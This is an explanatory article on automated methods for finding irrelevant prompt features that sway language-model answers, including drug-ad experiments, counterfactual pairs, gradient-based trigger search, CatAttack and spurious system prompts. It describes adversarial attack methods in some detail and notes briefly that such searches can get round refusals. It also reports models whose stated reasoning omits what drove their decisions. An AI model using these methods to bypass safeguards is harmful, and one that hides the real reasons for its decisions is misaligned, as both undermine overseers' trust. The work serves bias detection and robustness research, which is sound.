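# Automated discovery of prompt features that wrongly sway model answers

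## What counts as a prompt feature that wrongly sways an answer?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to a written input, called the prompt. People use these models to screen job applicants, assess loans and compare medical treatments. In each task, only some parts of the prompt should affect the answer. A loan decision, for example, should depend on the applicant's income but not on the typeface of the application. Irrelevant parts of the prompt often affect the answer anyway. Automated discovery of prompt features uses programs to look for these parts, so that people don't have to guess them first.

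A medical experiment from 2026 is a clear example. In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published that November in The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues gave 33 physician-written clinical cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same, according to Shryock (2026) in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, and the team analysed 258,559 responses. In the main experiment, the model had to pick one of four drugs. The ad described its product but didn't ask the model to recommend it, as Jeannot (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*.

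The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. The effect varied widely by model. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, but no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). In four combinations, the share rose from 0% to 100%; two of these were different models choosing dapagliflozin for heart failure.

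A physician reading the answers would have had little sign that an ad had influenced them. The ads mostly shifted the choice among clinically acceptable treatments, and they did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Shryock reports that only 29.9% of free-text responses mentioned the ad, although responses that chose the promoted drug repeated about half of the ad's arguments. The setting was artificial (one ad, pasted into the question, one question per conversation), and the researchers did not study whether anyone's prescription changed. But the comparison is very simple, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

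### Pairs, flips and effect sizes

A *prompt feature* is any describable property of the input, such as a single word, a tone, a layout or something the text implies about its writer. A *spurious feature* is one that changes the model's answer but has no bearing on the right answer. To test whether a feature affects a particular model, called the *target model*, researchers build a *counterfactual pair*, which is two inputs that differ as nearly as possible only in that feature. An example is a clinical case with the ad and the same case without it. A *flip* occurs when the target model makes different decisions on the two inputs. The *effect size* is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model gives a particular answer with the feature and without it.

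Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applications and makes two versions of each, one with the added line "The applicant plays in a chess club" and one without. The target model decides on all 2,000. The (invented) results are these:

| | Approves without the line | Rejects without the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves with the line** | 560 | 60 |
| **Rejects with the line** | 25 | 355 |

The model approves 620 of the 1,000 applications (62.0%) with the chess club and 585 (58.5%) without it, an effect size of 3.5 points in favour of chess players. The decision stayed the same on 915 pairs, so the difference comes entirely from the 85 flips. In 60 of these the model approved only the version with the chess club, and in 25 only the version without it, which gives (60 − 25) / 1,000 = 3.5%.

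If the 25 were 60 and the 355 were 320, the effect size would be zero, but 120 decisions would still differ between the two versions. An average can therefore show no effect even when individual decisions change, and the formal definition of the property we want a model to have accounts for this.

That definition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be some piece of information that should not influence a prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have read had Z taken the value z, with all else left alone. A model that makes such predictions, written f, has *counterfactual invariance* with respect to Z when its output stays the same whichever value Z takes:

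f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from exceptions of probability zero. In the loan example, z is "mentions the chess club" and z′ is "does not", and the equation has to hold for each application separately. A model with 60 flips each way violates it, even though its approval rates match. Veitch and colleagues make the same point in general terms: equal distributions of predictions under z and z′ are a weaker condition than invariance.

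They were thinking of classifiers, which return one label for one text. A chatbot writes paragraphs, and two good answers to a man and a woman may differ in every pronoun. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore ask for equality in substance. They write H(Y) for what matters in a response Y: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For two prompts x and x′ that differ only in an irrelevant feature, they require

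p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h.

In words, a given piece of advice should be about as likely under one prompt as under the other. H is the difficult part, because nobody has a general formula for extracting the substance of free text, so researchers use a stand-in. Some restrict the model to yes-or-no answers. Others have a second model compare or score the answers, but that model may have sensitivities of its own.

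### An answer is a rate

The second formula uses probabilities because a language model normally draws its words at random from a distribution it has computed, so its answer to the same prompt can vary. Turning down the randomness does not fully remove this variation. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) treats it as established that identical prompts give different answers even under nominally deterministic settings.

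A single flipped answer is therefore poor evidence that a feature matters. Suppose a model approves an application 70% of the time, whether or not it mentions a chess club. If we draw one decision for each version, the two will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, even though the feature has no influence. *BiAxisBias* (2026) measured this problem on 320 combinations of a model and a statement. Three calls with exactly the same prompt produced at least one change of answer in 6.3% of the combinations, while three differently worded but equivalent prompts did so in 10.5% on average. Wording did matter, with a gap of 4.25 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 7.5), but counting only the changes across wordings would have attributed a good deal of noise to wording.

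An influence is a change in a rate, so one needs many draws to see it. One way is to repeat each prompt. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) samples every prompt 30 times and reports a bias only when at least 20 of the 30 responses agree on one of several valid answers. But if a provider stores answers and returns them for repeated prompts, the model will look steadier than it is. The other way is to draw once per version and use a great many different pairs. Random flips are then equally likely in either direction and tend to cancel in the effect size, and a paired significance test can be used to check whether the remaining imbalance is more than chance. Single draws cannot show whether the bank's 60 flips each way are noise or the effect of a feature that helps some applicants and hurts others. To separate the two, the bank would have to put the same applications to the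 model again.

### A shift and a wrong shift

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. The descriptive meaning is a systematic shift, in which the feature moves the answer in a consistent direction. The normative meaning adds that the shift is unfair or mistaken. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly adopts the descriptive meaning and leaves the normative question to a later audit, because whether a shift is unfair or mistaken depends on the task.

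One of their findings shows why the distinction is useful. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, 2,500 loan applications in pairs that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other, without giving religion as a reason in either. Among pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion in their stated reasoning. These results establish a descriptive bias. Most people would also call it a normative bias because religion should not decide a loan, but that judgment depends on a view about lending that more samples could not establish.

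Other cases are harder to judge. Veitch and colleagues discuss a program that predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the text of the review and changes its prediction when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". The actor's name hints at the genre, and genre may be correlated with ratings. They think each analyst has to judge whether that dependence is spurious for the intended use. The drug ads fall somewhere in between. Unlike a name, an ad contains claims about the drug, and a model could in principle learn something true from them. But the ad contains no information about the patient and is there because somebody paid for it, so a jump from never choosing a drug to always choosing it is hard to defend as learning.

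An irrelevant influence can also improve answers. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) placed text unrelated to the task before reasoning and question-answering problems, using models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and found that it could raise accuracy, often matching or exceeding prompts that other methods had optimised for the task. By the descriptive definition these are strong influences. A safety team would probably not prioritise them, although they show that the model's performance depends on something it should not. A search method that reports only effect sizes does not establish whether a feature is relevant, so that must be decided separately.

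### Where the sensitivities come from

Nobody programs a model to favour chess players. Such dependences come from training, and by at least two routes.

The older and better understood route is *shortcut learning*, where a model learns a superficial pattern that happens to predict the right answer in its training data instead of what makes the answer right. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways such patterns get into data. The first is a common cause. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers and also click "helpful" more readily, cheerful wording will predict helpfulness without contributing to it. The second is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, "horror" will predict a high score in that dataset and perhaps nowhere else. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem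 because a model that relies on either pattern does well on more data of the same kind and fails only when the pattern changes.

Language models learn shortcuts of this sort on a large scale. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models associate the grammatical form of a sentence with a subject area and rely on this association for some of their accuracy. People can exploit the association to get around a model's refusals. The evidence is strongest for models whose training data the researchers could identify. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), chance associations in training text also lead models to make consistent, high-confidence errors, which persist in larger models.

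The second route is training on ratings. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People or other models judge which answers are better, a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements as a score, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If the score reacts to something irrelevant, the language model can learn to react to it too. Demir and colleagues observed this. Their reward model tended to give the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They first tuned a small language model (4 billion parameters) only on conversations without any reference to people, then trained it against that reward model for 1,000 steps. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between demographic groups grew. Four modified training methods slowed the growth, but none stopped it. The experiment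 covered one small model and two attributes, race and gender, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The mechanism is general, however. The standard training method they used compares answers to the same prompt with one another, but never compares answers across the two halves of a counterfactual pair, so nothing in it corrects a growing difference between them.

### From lists to search

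The obvious approach is to list known biases and test for each. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes one such study, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York combined each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 patient profiles and collected 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The models sometimes changed the triage priority, tests or treatment they recommended based on the patient's social background, even though the clinical details were identical.

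A test like that covers only the features its designers chose. The thirty-two profiles vary who the patient is, so even a perfect score on them would have revealed nothing about the effect of advertisements. Adding features to the list is of limited help, because each one multiplies the number of prompts and because people list what they already suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model propose the features for hiring, lending and university admission. They found the familiar sensitivities to gender, race, religion and ethnicity, but also effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing, which earlier manual analyses had not covered. Good results on the listed features can also be misleading. In work by Demir and colleagues, one training method did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no fairness tests but clearly worse when the model wrote freely.

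Reading the answers is also not enough to find these features. In the drug ad case, most of the free-text responses never mentioned the ad. An automated search must propose features that nobody has listed, test whether each one shifts the rate of some answer, and decide which of the confirmed shifts matter, since the list may be long and mostly trivial. This last step has been the least automated so far, because it requires a normative judgement that measurement alone does not settle.

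Researchers have developed four main families of method, which differ mostly in where they start:

- Adversarial rewording starts from the prompt: a program rewrites it again and again and keeps the versions that move the answer furthest.
- Counterfactual editing starts from a *candidate bias*, a feature that someone or some model has proposed but nobody has tested, and adds or removes that feature across many inputs while holding the rest fixed.
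- Red-teaming agents are language models that question the target model over many steps, form guesses about what drives its behaviour and choose the next test accordingly.
- Attribution starts from an answer the model has already given and assigns each part of the input an *attribution score*, a number for how much that part contributed.

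## Can a search over rewordings find what moves a model?

Adversarial rewording treats finding spurious features as an optimisation problem. This works well for finding individual prompts that a model answers wrongly, but it is much harder to work out from those prompts which features the model is sensitive to.

### The search problem

Let x be a prompt, r(x) the rate at which the target model gives a particular answer to it, and S(x) the set of all rewordings that mean the same as x. The program looks for the rewording x* that shifts the rate most:

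x* = the x′ in S(x) for which |r(x′) − r(x)| is largest.

For an exam question, r is the rate of correct answers, and the program looks for the biggest drop. For a shopping question, r could be how often the model names a certain brand.

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) uses TextAttack, a software library that divides a search over rewordings into four parts. A goal function defines success, for instance any wrong answer. Transformations propose edits, such as swapping one word for another. Constraints reject edits that damage the meaning or grammar, and a search method decides which edits to try next.

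The constraints on meaning are the weak part of these searches, because no program can decide with certainty whether two texts mean the same thing, so researchers use approximate checks. *MathAttack* (2023) identifies the words that a maths problem's logic depends on and allows changes only to the others. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks models that pick out parts of an image from a written instruction, has a language model grade each rewording from 1 to 5 and accepts only those graded 5. Other searches compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

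Even a search that perfectly preserved the prompt's meaning would miss many spurious features. For example, it could never add an applicant's religion or a drug ad, because either would change what the prompt says. Some searches therefore require only that the right answer stay the same, which allows them to insert irrelevant text.

### Average and worst case

Random paraphrases show how much a model's answers change under ordinary rewording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models this way in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, then compared each model's answers to the original question and its paraphrases. They used each model's most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain the differences. On average, models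 gave more than one answer on 15% to 30% of the questions.

Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 models did worse than on the original wording, five did about as well and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Scores may have dropped because the models had seen the published questions in training and partly remembered them. Lunardi and colleagues found a tendency consistent with this for older tests, but it was not statistically significant. They planned to have people check the paraphrases but had not yet done so, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable responses to a question whose meaning had changed.

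Each additional paraphrase raised the share of questions that got more than one answer, so the worst case over many paraphrases can be much worse than the average. If each rewording had a 5% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others, at least one of five rewordings would change it on 23% of questions, at least one of 20 on 64%, and at least one of 100 on more than 99%. The true growth is slower because real rewordings resemble one another, but a worst-case figure still means little unless readers know how many rewordings were tried.

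A directed search works better than trying rewordings at random. Dubrovsky and colleagues had a language model paraphrase MMLU questions and kept the paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fail without affecting two other models. Qwen's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. They then trained the paraphrasing model to prefer its successful paraphrases over its failed ones, and after three rounds Qwen's accuracy was 71%. When they relaxed the requirement that the other models be unaffected, the paraphrases often lost the original question's meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also trains a generator to find damaging paraphrases. It argues that most paraphrase tests choose rewordings for faithfulness and variety, without looking for the patterns that expose unstable answers.

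Even tiny edits to a prompt can drastically change a model's answers. Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Whisperer*, replaced a few words with synonyms in prompts that asked for recommendations, such as the best laptop brand. They generated many candidate prompts and used the model's internal word probabilities to pick the one most likely to produce a chosen brand. The largest increase in how often a model mentioned the brand was 78.3 percentage points. When they searched for prompts that reduced mentions instead, the largest decrease was 98.2 points. These are the extremes among 524 prompts, on open models that are now old. Unusually, the study also tested whether people notice the edits. Participants saw nothing odd about the altered prompts, although they did notice the promoted brands more often.

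### Rules, triggers and formats

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, introduced the oldest method that still shapes the field. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's prediction. Then they looked for replacement rules that many of these paraphrases shared, such as changing "What" to "Which" before a noun. People reviewed the rules and discarded any that altered the meaning. This left a short list of general statements about the model that anyone could check on new sentences.

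Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the paraphrase and looked for a few words that would push a model towards a chosen answer on any input. In their notation, t is an input, a is the trigger placed in front of it, ỹ is the answer the attacker wants, and L is the loss, a number that is low when the model considers ỹ likely. The search looks for

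the a that minimises the average of L(ỹ, f(a; t)) over all inputs t.

Trying every word in every position would take far too long, so they used the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the loss fastest. The search has four steps:

1. Start with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the" and attach it to a batch of inputs.
2. Compute the average gradient g of the loss at each trigger word.
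3. For every word w in the vocabulary, estimate the effect of putting it in position i as (e_w − e_i) · g, where e_w and e_i are the embeddings of the new word and the current one. Keep the words with the lowest estimates.
4. Try combinations of these candidates on the batch, keep the best, and repeat with a new batch.

This requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the makers of commercial models rarely give. The search was run on the small models of the time. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative. With words of obvious sentiment banned from the trigger, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one of them label 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow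 from the first as contradictions.

The trigger method does not guarantee that the right answer stays the same. For example, adding "Nobody" to the start of a sentence could reasonably change how a reader understands it. This is less of a problem for the film reviews, where the added words don't describe the film's quality.

Layout is safer to vary than wording, because changing a colon to a dash or adding a line break leaves the words unchanged. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, sampled plausible formats for the same task and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and the worst. For several open models of the time, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Some sensitivity of this kind may come from the scoring, since a program that expects one exact answer format can mark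 a correct answer wrong. Because the search space consists of separators, spacing and similar choices, any feature the search finds already has a description.

### Searches that use language models

Since then, language models have taken over much of the work of proposing edits. They write fluent text. The search needs only the target model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, by Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), presents CatAttack, a search for irrelevant sentences that cause errors in mathematics. It targeted *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Querying such models thousands of times is slow and expensive, so the search ran on a cheaper model. GPT-4o proposed distracting text, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the problem with the text attached, and a third model judged whether the answer was wrong (The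 Decoder, *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*). The team then tried the most effective sentences on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, and, according to heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models*, on OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

In the best-known result, adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to a maths problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Overall, the triggers raised the likelihood of an error by more than 300%. These are relative figures, so they give little indication of how often the models failed. Rises from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both increases of 300%. Triggers also made some answers longer without making them wrong. In at least 16% of cases, the response at least doubled in length, according to Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat*. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect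 may be quite different on current ones.

CatAttack is useful for discovery because its sentences worked on many problems and on models other than the one used to find them. A remark about cats obviously doesn't change the right answer to a sum, so no judge is needed to check that the meaning is preserved. The feature is also easy to describe, at least roughly, as an unrelated remark after the question. Finding out whether cats matter, or whether any remark of that length would work, requires comparing many such remarks.

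*Dive into Ambiguity* (Wang and Huang, 2026) searches over rewrites of the question itself. Its method borrows from A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes that always continues from the most promising point reached so far. Here, each point is a version of the question. The program writes five variants of the current version, scores them, adds them to a queue and continues from the best version in the queue, for up to 20 attempts. The score can combine how much of the text has changed, how far its embedding is from those of ordinary paraphrases, and how close the target model's answer is to a chosen wrong answer.

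The researchers noticed that successive rewrites grew more alike, which left the search with little new to try, so they varied how much each step changed the wording. At some steps a single model makes light edits, and at others several models propose and debate heavier ones. The table gives the share of 128 common-sense questions on which the search caused an error within 20 attempts.

| Target model | Random reference point | Guided by the model's answer | Best schedule of light and heavy rewriting |
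|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.0% | 27.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 25.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.1% | 44.5% | 75.8% |

Guidance alone helped less than one might expect, and not at all on Llama 2. Varying the rewriting produced larger gains. Some of the successful rewrites also lost part of the question's meaning. Rewrites drifted furthest from the original question when only the target's answer guided the search, and the heaviest rewriting also made the text harder to read. A person might struggle with some of these questions too. Wang and Huang did not test reasoning models, the kind that CatAttack studied.

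The same kind of search can attack a model's safety training. The goal function then rewards compliance with a request that the model should refuse, and the search rewords the request or adds text around it. Some of these methods need access to the model's internal parameters, while others need only its replies. Their success implies that whether a model refuses depends partly on how somebody asks.

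### Prompts with no apparent connection to the task

*Spurious Prompts*, from May 2026, went furthest in using irrelevant text. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for unrelated texts to use as system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's question). Their search uses only the target model's outputs.

A generator, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions forbid any mention of the subject and discourage general advice such as checking the result or finding the correct answer. A filter then rejects every candidate that contains a word from a hand-made list. For mathematics, the list includes "equation", "calculate" and "number". Prompts for medical questions may not mention patients or treatment. The program scores the remaining prompts on training questions, keeps the best five and has the generator turn them into 24 new ones. It does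 this three times, mostly on fresh questions so that the prompts don't merely fit the old ones. It then picks the winner on a separate set of questions and measures the reported result on a third set.

The winning prompts are odd texts about lighthouse keepers, silent bells and burnt scrolls. The table compares their average accuracy over seven tests with that of the best of seven general-purpose prompts (such as an instruction to think step by step) and that of PromptWizard, a program that openly optimises a prompt for the task.

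| Target model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The search found prompts that beat an ordinary one on the two larger models, but not on the two small ones. The comparison with general-purpose prompts is also uneven, because only the search's prompts were tuned on labelled questions from each test.

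The researchers also searched for prompts that make a model choose option A whatever the question. On three tests, Qwen3.5-27B chose A at least 99% of the time with a spurious prompt, compared with about 90% with a direct order to always pick the first answer. On one test, OLMo-3-7B chose A 74% of the time with the spurious prompt and 24% with the direct order. Spurious prompts worked less well for other goals. A direct order made Qwen3.5-27B answer with a prime number 66% of the time, compared with 15% for the spurious prompt, and 15% may be close to how often its ordinary answers are prime.

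These prompts may not be irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers found that the prompts' embeddings were about as dissimilar to those of the task descriptions as random text is, but that comparison mostly measures topic, and a prompt about another topic can still carry an instruction. Their example for option A describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud and all later ones vanish, which is a metaphorical instruction to pick the first option. Several of the accuracy prompts likewise describe a set of objects of which exactly one fits, so they keep the structure of the task even though the word filter removed its vocabulary.

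An experiment with gibberish supports this reading. The researchers had the generator write prompts of mostly meaningless strings, with a few English words specifying the answer format. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy as much as the coherent prompts did (55% and 54%). But they failed to steer the model towards option A, which it chose 57% of the time, down from nearly 100% with coherent prompts. Steering towards a particular option apparently requires meaningful text.

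The gain in accuracy may come from a limit on answer length. The models had to finish each answer within 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, so a model that worked through a hard problem at length would often run out of space. Many of the winning prompts call for short answers, and so do the English fragments in the gibberish. The best all-purpose prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is an instruction to leave out every explanation and give only the result. If the limit is the cause, the search found that short answers score better under a tight limit, and details such as the lighthouses and bells don't contribute to the gain. Repeating the tests with a longer limit would show whether this explanation is right.

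The prompts found for OLMo-3-7B also transferred poorly to other models and tests. With the prompt for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo scored 90% on that test, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 38%, well below the 53% it reached with a prompt of its own. Transfer between tests was sometimes worse. With the prompt for medical questions, OLMo's score on GSM8K fell to 14%, and the two smaller models scored 2% or less. Scores so close to zero suggest that the prompt made the models answer in the wrong format, perhaps by asking for a letter where the test required a number. Prompts transferred with some success only between the two maths tests.

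### From a string to a feature

A successful search returns a piece of text, and a safety team needs a description. "Nobody" and "zoning tapping fiennes" came out of the same algorithm, but they are worth very different amounts. The other strong triggers for the same task included "never", "nothing" and "none", so the list practically names its own feature, negation. Wallace and colleagues could connect the triggers to known biases in the training data. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is a fact about one model, and it gives no hint of what other text would have the same effect. (If somebody has planted a trigger in a model on purpose, an exact string may be the whole answer, but that is a special case.)

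Testing whether a text's effect transfers is the easiest way to tell whether it is an accident of one model's parameters. If the text also works on new questions, in new tasks and on other models, the effect probably has a more general cause. Dubrovsky and colleagues searched for word changes that hurt only one model. Their changes lowered Mistral-7B's score on MMLU questions from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. Such edits are at best evidence about Mistral-7B alone. A search can also aim for transfer. *Spurious Prompts* looked for a single prompt per model that would work across all seven tests. The one it found for Qwen3.5-27B did as well on average as the seven specialised prompts. It was also the easiest to understand, since it simply told the model to give only the result. For OLMo-3-7B, the single prompt did about four points worse than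 the specialised ones.

Transfer shows that something general affects the models but doesn't identify it. To identify it, researchers collect many successful texts and look for what they share. *Spurious Prompts* did this on a small scale. In five independent searches on one test, the best prompts all had the same seven components, including a role, a duty, a tone of voice and a list of prohibitions. Removing any one component lowered the accuracy. Researchers can also sort the edits by type before measuring their effects. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) did so for five models and 120 tasks, and found that changes to the forms of words tended to help more than changes to sentence structure, though this depended on the task. The replacement rules of Ribeiro and colleagues go further, because each rule describes an edit that a program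 can apply to new sentences.

Plausible labels are easy to produce, so Wang and Huang built a test of them into their search. A language model reads the successful rewrites and proposes mechanisms behind them, such as excessive elaboration, a shift of tone or a hidden presupposition. The program then passes a label, as a short hint, to the models that write new rewrites. If the label describes what caused the errors, the new rewrites should cause more of them. With one label as a hint, the average success rate within 20 attempts rose from 28.9% to 62.9%. With five labels at once it was only 31.8%, and with ten it was 43.4%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to overlapping hints and estimate that about half of the labels are valid.

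Even for a label that passes, this test shows only that rewriting in a certain style produces errors more often. The rewrites differ from the original in length, vocabulary, difficulty and other ways, any of which could be responsible. The label is therefore only a candidate bias, and testing it requires counterfactual pairs.

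## How can biases that nobody has listed be proposed and tested?

In most studies that use counterfactual pairs, people choose the features to test. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), for example, swaps features that should not matter and counts how often a model's decision flips. It argues that the standard bias tests measure whether a model associates groups with stereotypes, but not whether those associations change any decision.

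*Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (Kruspe, 2024) gives an example of a bias that few people would think to list. Asked for a story about a tall friend and a short friend and their careers, ChatGPT made the tall friend a firefighter and the short one a primary school teacher. A single story could be chance, but a model with this tendency might also judge job applicants by their height. Kruspe suggests looking for unanticipated biases using measures of a model's uncertainty and methods that explain its decisions.

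Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to guess which features might matter, another to write the edits, and a statistical test to decide which guesses hold up. They applied this method to 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In each task, the target model reasons in writing and then says yes or no. The program needs only this output from the target model. It reports only *unstated influences*, which are features that change the decision but are not given as a reason for it in the written reasoning.

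### From 30 inputs to 321 candidates

The program converts all the inputs for a task into embeddings, groups similar ones into ten clusters and takes three inputs from each. The proposing model, OpenAI's o3, receives only these 30 examples and none of the target model's answers, so it can't fit its proposals to chance patterns in those answers.

For each candidate bias, o3 writes a title with a direction (such as "Higher – Spanish language ability"), one instruction for adding the feature, one for removing it, and a short guide for recognising the feature in the target's stated reasoning. o3 is instructed to prefer general categories to exact details, so that one edit can work on many inputs. It is also instructed to look for factors that should not matter and to think about what a "malicious or biased human" might pick up on. This framing suits familiar social biases but is less likely to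 turn up sensitivities peculiar to language models, such as a reaction to colons and dashes.

Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 candidate features, of which 91 were near-duplicates. For each of the remaining 556, a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote pairs of inputs, one with the feature and one without. GPT-5.2 then rated up to 100 pairs per candidate from 1 to 5 on how cleanly the edit isolated the feature. A candidate passed if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This check removed 235 candidates (42%) and left 321.

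Candidate biases failed most often in hiring (65%), because an edit to a résumé easily changes the applicant's qualifications. To test for a preference for prestigious schools, GPT-4.1-mini replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. To make applicants seem older, it added jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave them more experience.

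Résumé length failed the check because shortening a résumé also removed relevant information. The shortened résumés were 35% shorter on average and had lost accomplishments and details of past jobs, so a model that preferred the long versions might have preferred the better-documented applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues tried three ways of changing length or wordiness, all of which failed the check, and concluded that the program could not change a résumé's length without changing its content. When a feature is tied this closely to relevant information, the method leaves it untested, so its absence from the results is not evidence that it doesn't affect the model's answers. Age in hiring also went untested, although a different edit, such as adding a birth year, might have isolated it.

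The check depends on a language model's judgement. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs, and 80% of these ratings were within one point of GPT-5.2's. This is modest support, since one point can separate a bad pair, rated 3, from an acceptable one, rated 4.

### Counting the flips

The target model decides once on each version of an input, and the program applies *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the feature, and c the number in which it approves only the version without it. The test statistic is

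(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose that 2,500 loan applications produce these (illustrative) results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved only with the feature (b) | 224 |
| Approved only without the feature (c) | 132 |
| Same decision on both versions | 2,144 |

The effect size is (224 − 132) / 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points, as large as the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. To test whether chance could explain it, suppose the feature made no difference on balance. Each of the 356 flips would then be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect 178 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √356 / 2, or about 9.4. The observed 224 is 46 above that, or 4.9 standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of this distance, 92² / 356 = 23.8. The *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large in either direction,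 is about one in a million.

The test does not use the 2,144 pairs with unchanged decisions. If the same flips had come from 10,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 23.8, but the effect size would be only 0.9 points. A significant result therefore shows that an effect exists, but the effect size is needed to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

Because the model answers each version only once, random flips in its answers make a real effect harder to detect. The test also misses any feature that helps as many applicants as it harms.

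The approximation used to turn the statistic into a p-value is poor when there are few flips. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses McNemar's test to compare classifiers, switches to the mid-p test, based on coin-toss probabilities, when there are fewer than 20 discordant cases. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found the mid-p test to be better than the traditional exact test.

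### Many candidates and repeated looks

For Claude Sonnet 4, 84 candidate biases in loan decisions reached the testing stage. Even if none had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about four false findings on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each candidate needs a p-value below 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. This keeps the chance of even one false finding in the whole run to at most 5%. The illustrative feature passes, with a p-value of one in a million.

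The correction applies separately to each run, so about one of the 21 runs (seven models on three tasks) could contain a false finding by chance. This is a minor concern because the researchers report 52 findings in total.

Testing every candidate on every input would be wasteful, so the program works in stages. It starts with 200 inputs and keeps enlarging the sample. But checking the results after every stage gives chance several opportunities to produce a significant result. The program therefore uses a rule from clinical trials, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, that sets very strict thresholds early on and relaxes them as data accumulates:

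threshold = 2(1 − Φ(z / √t)).

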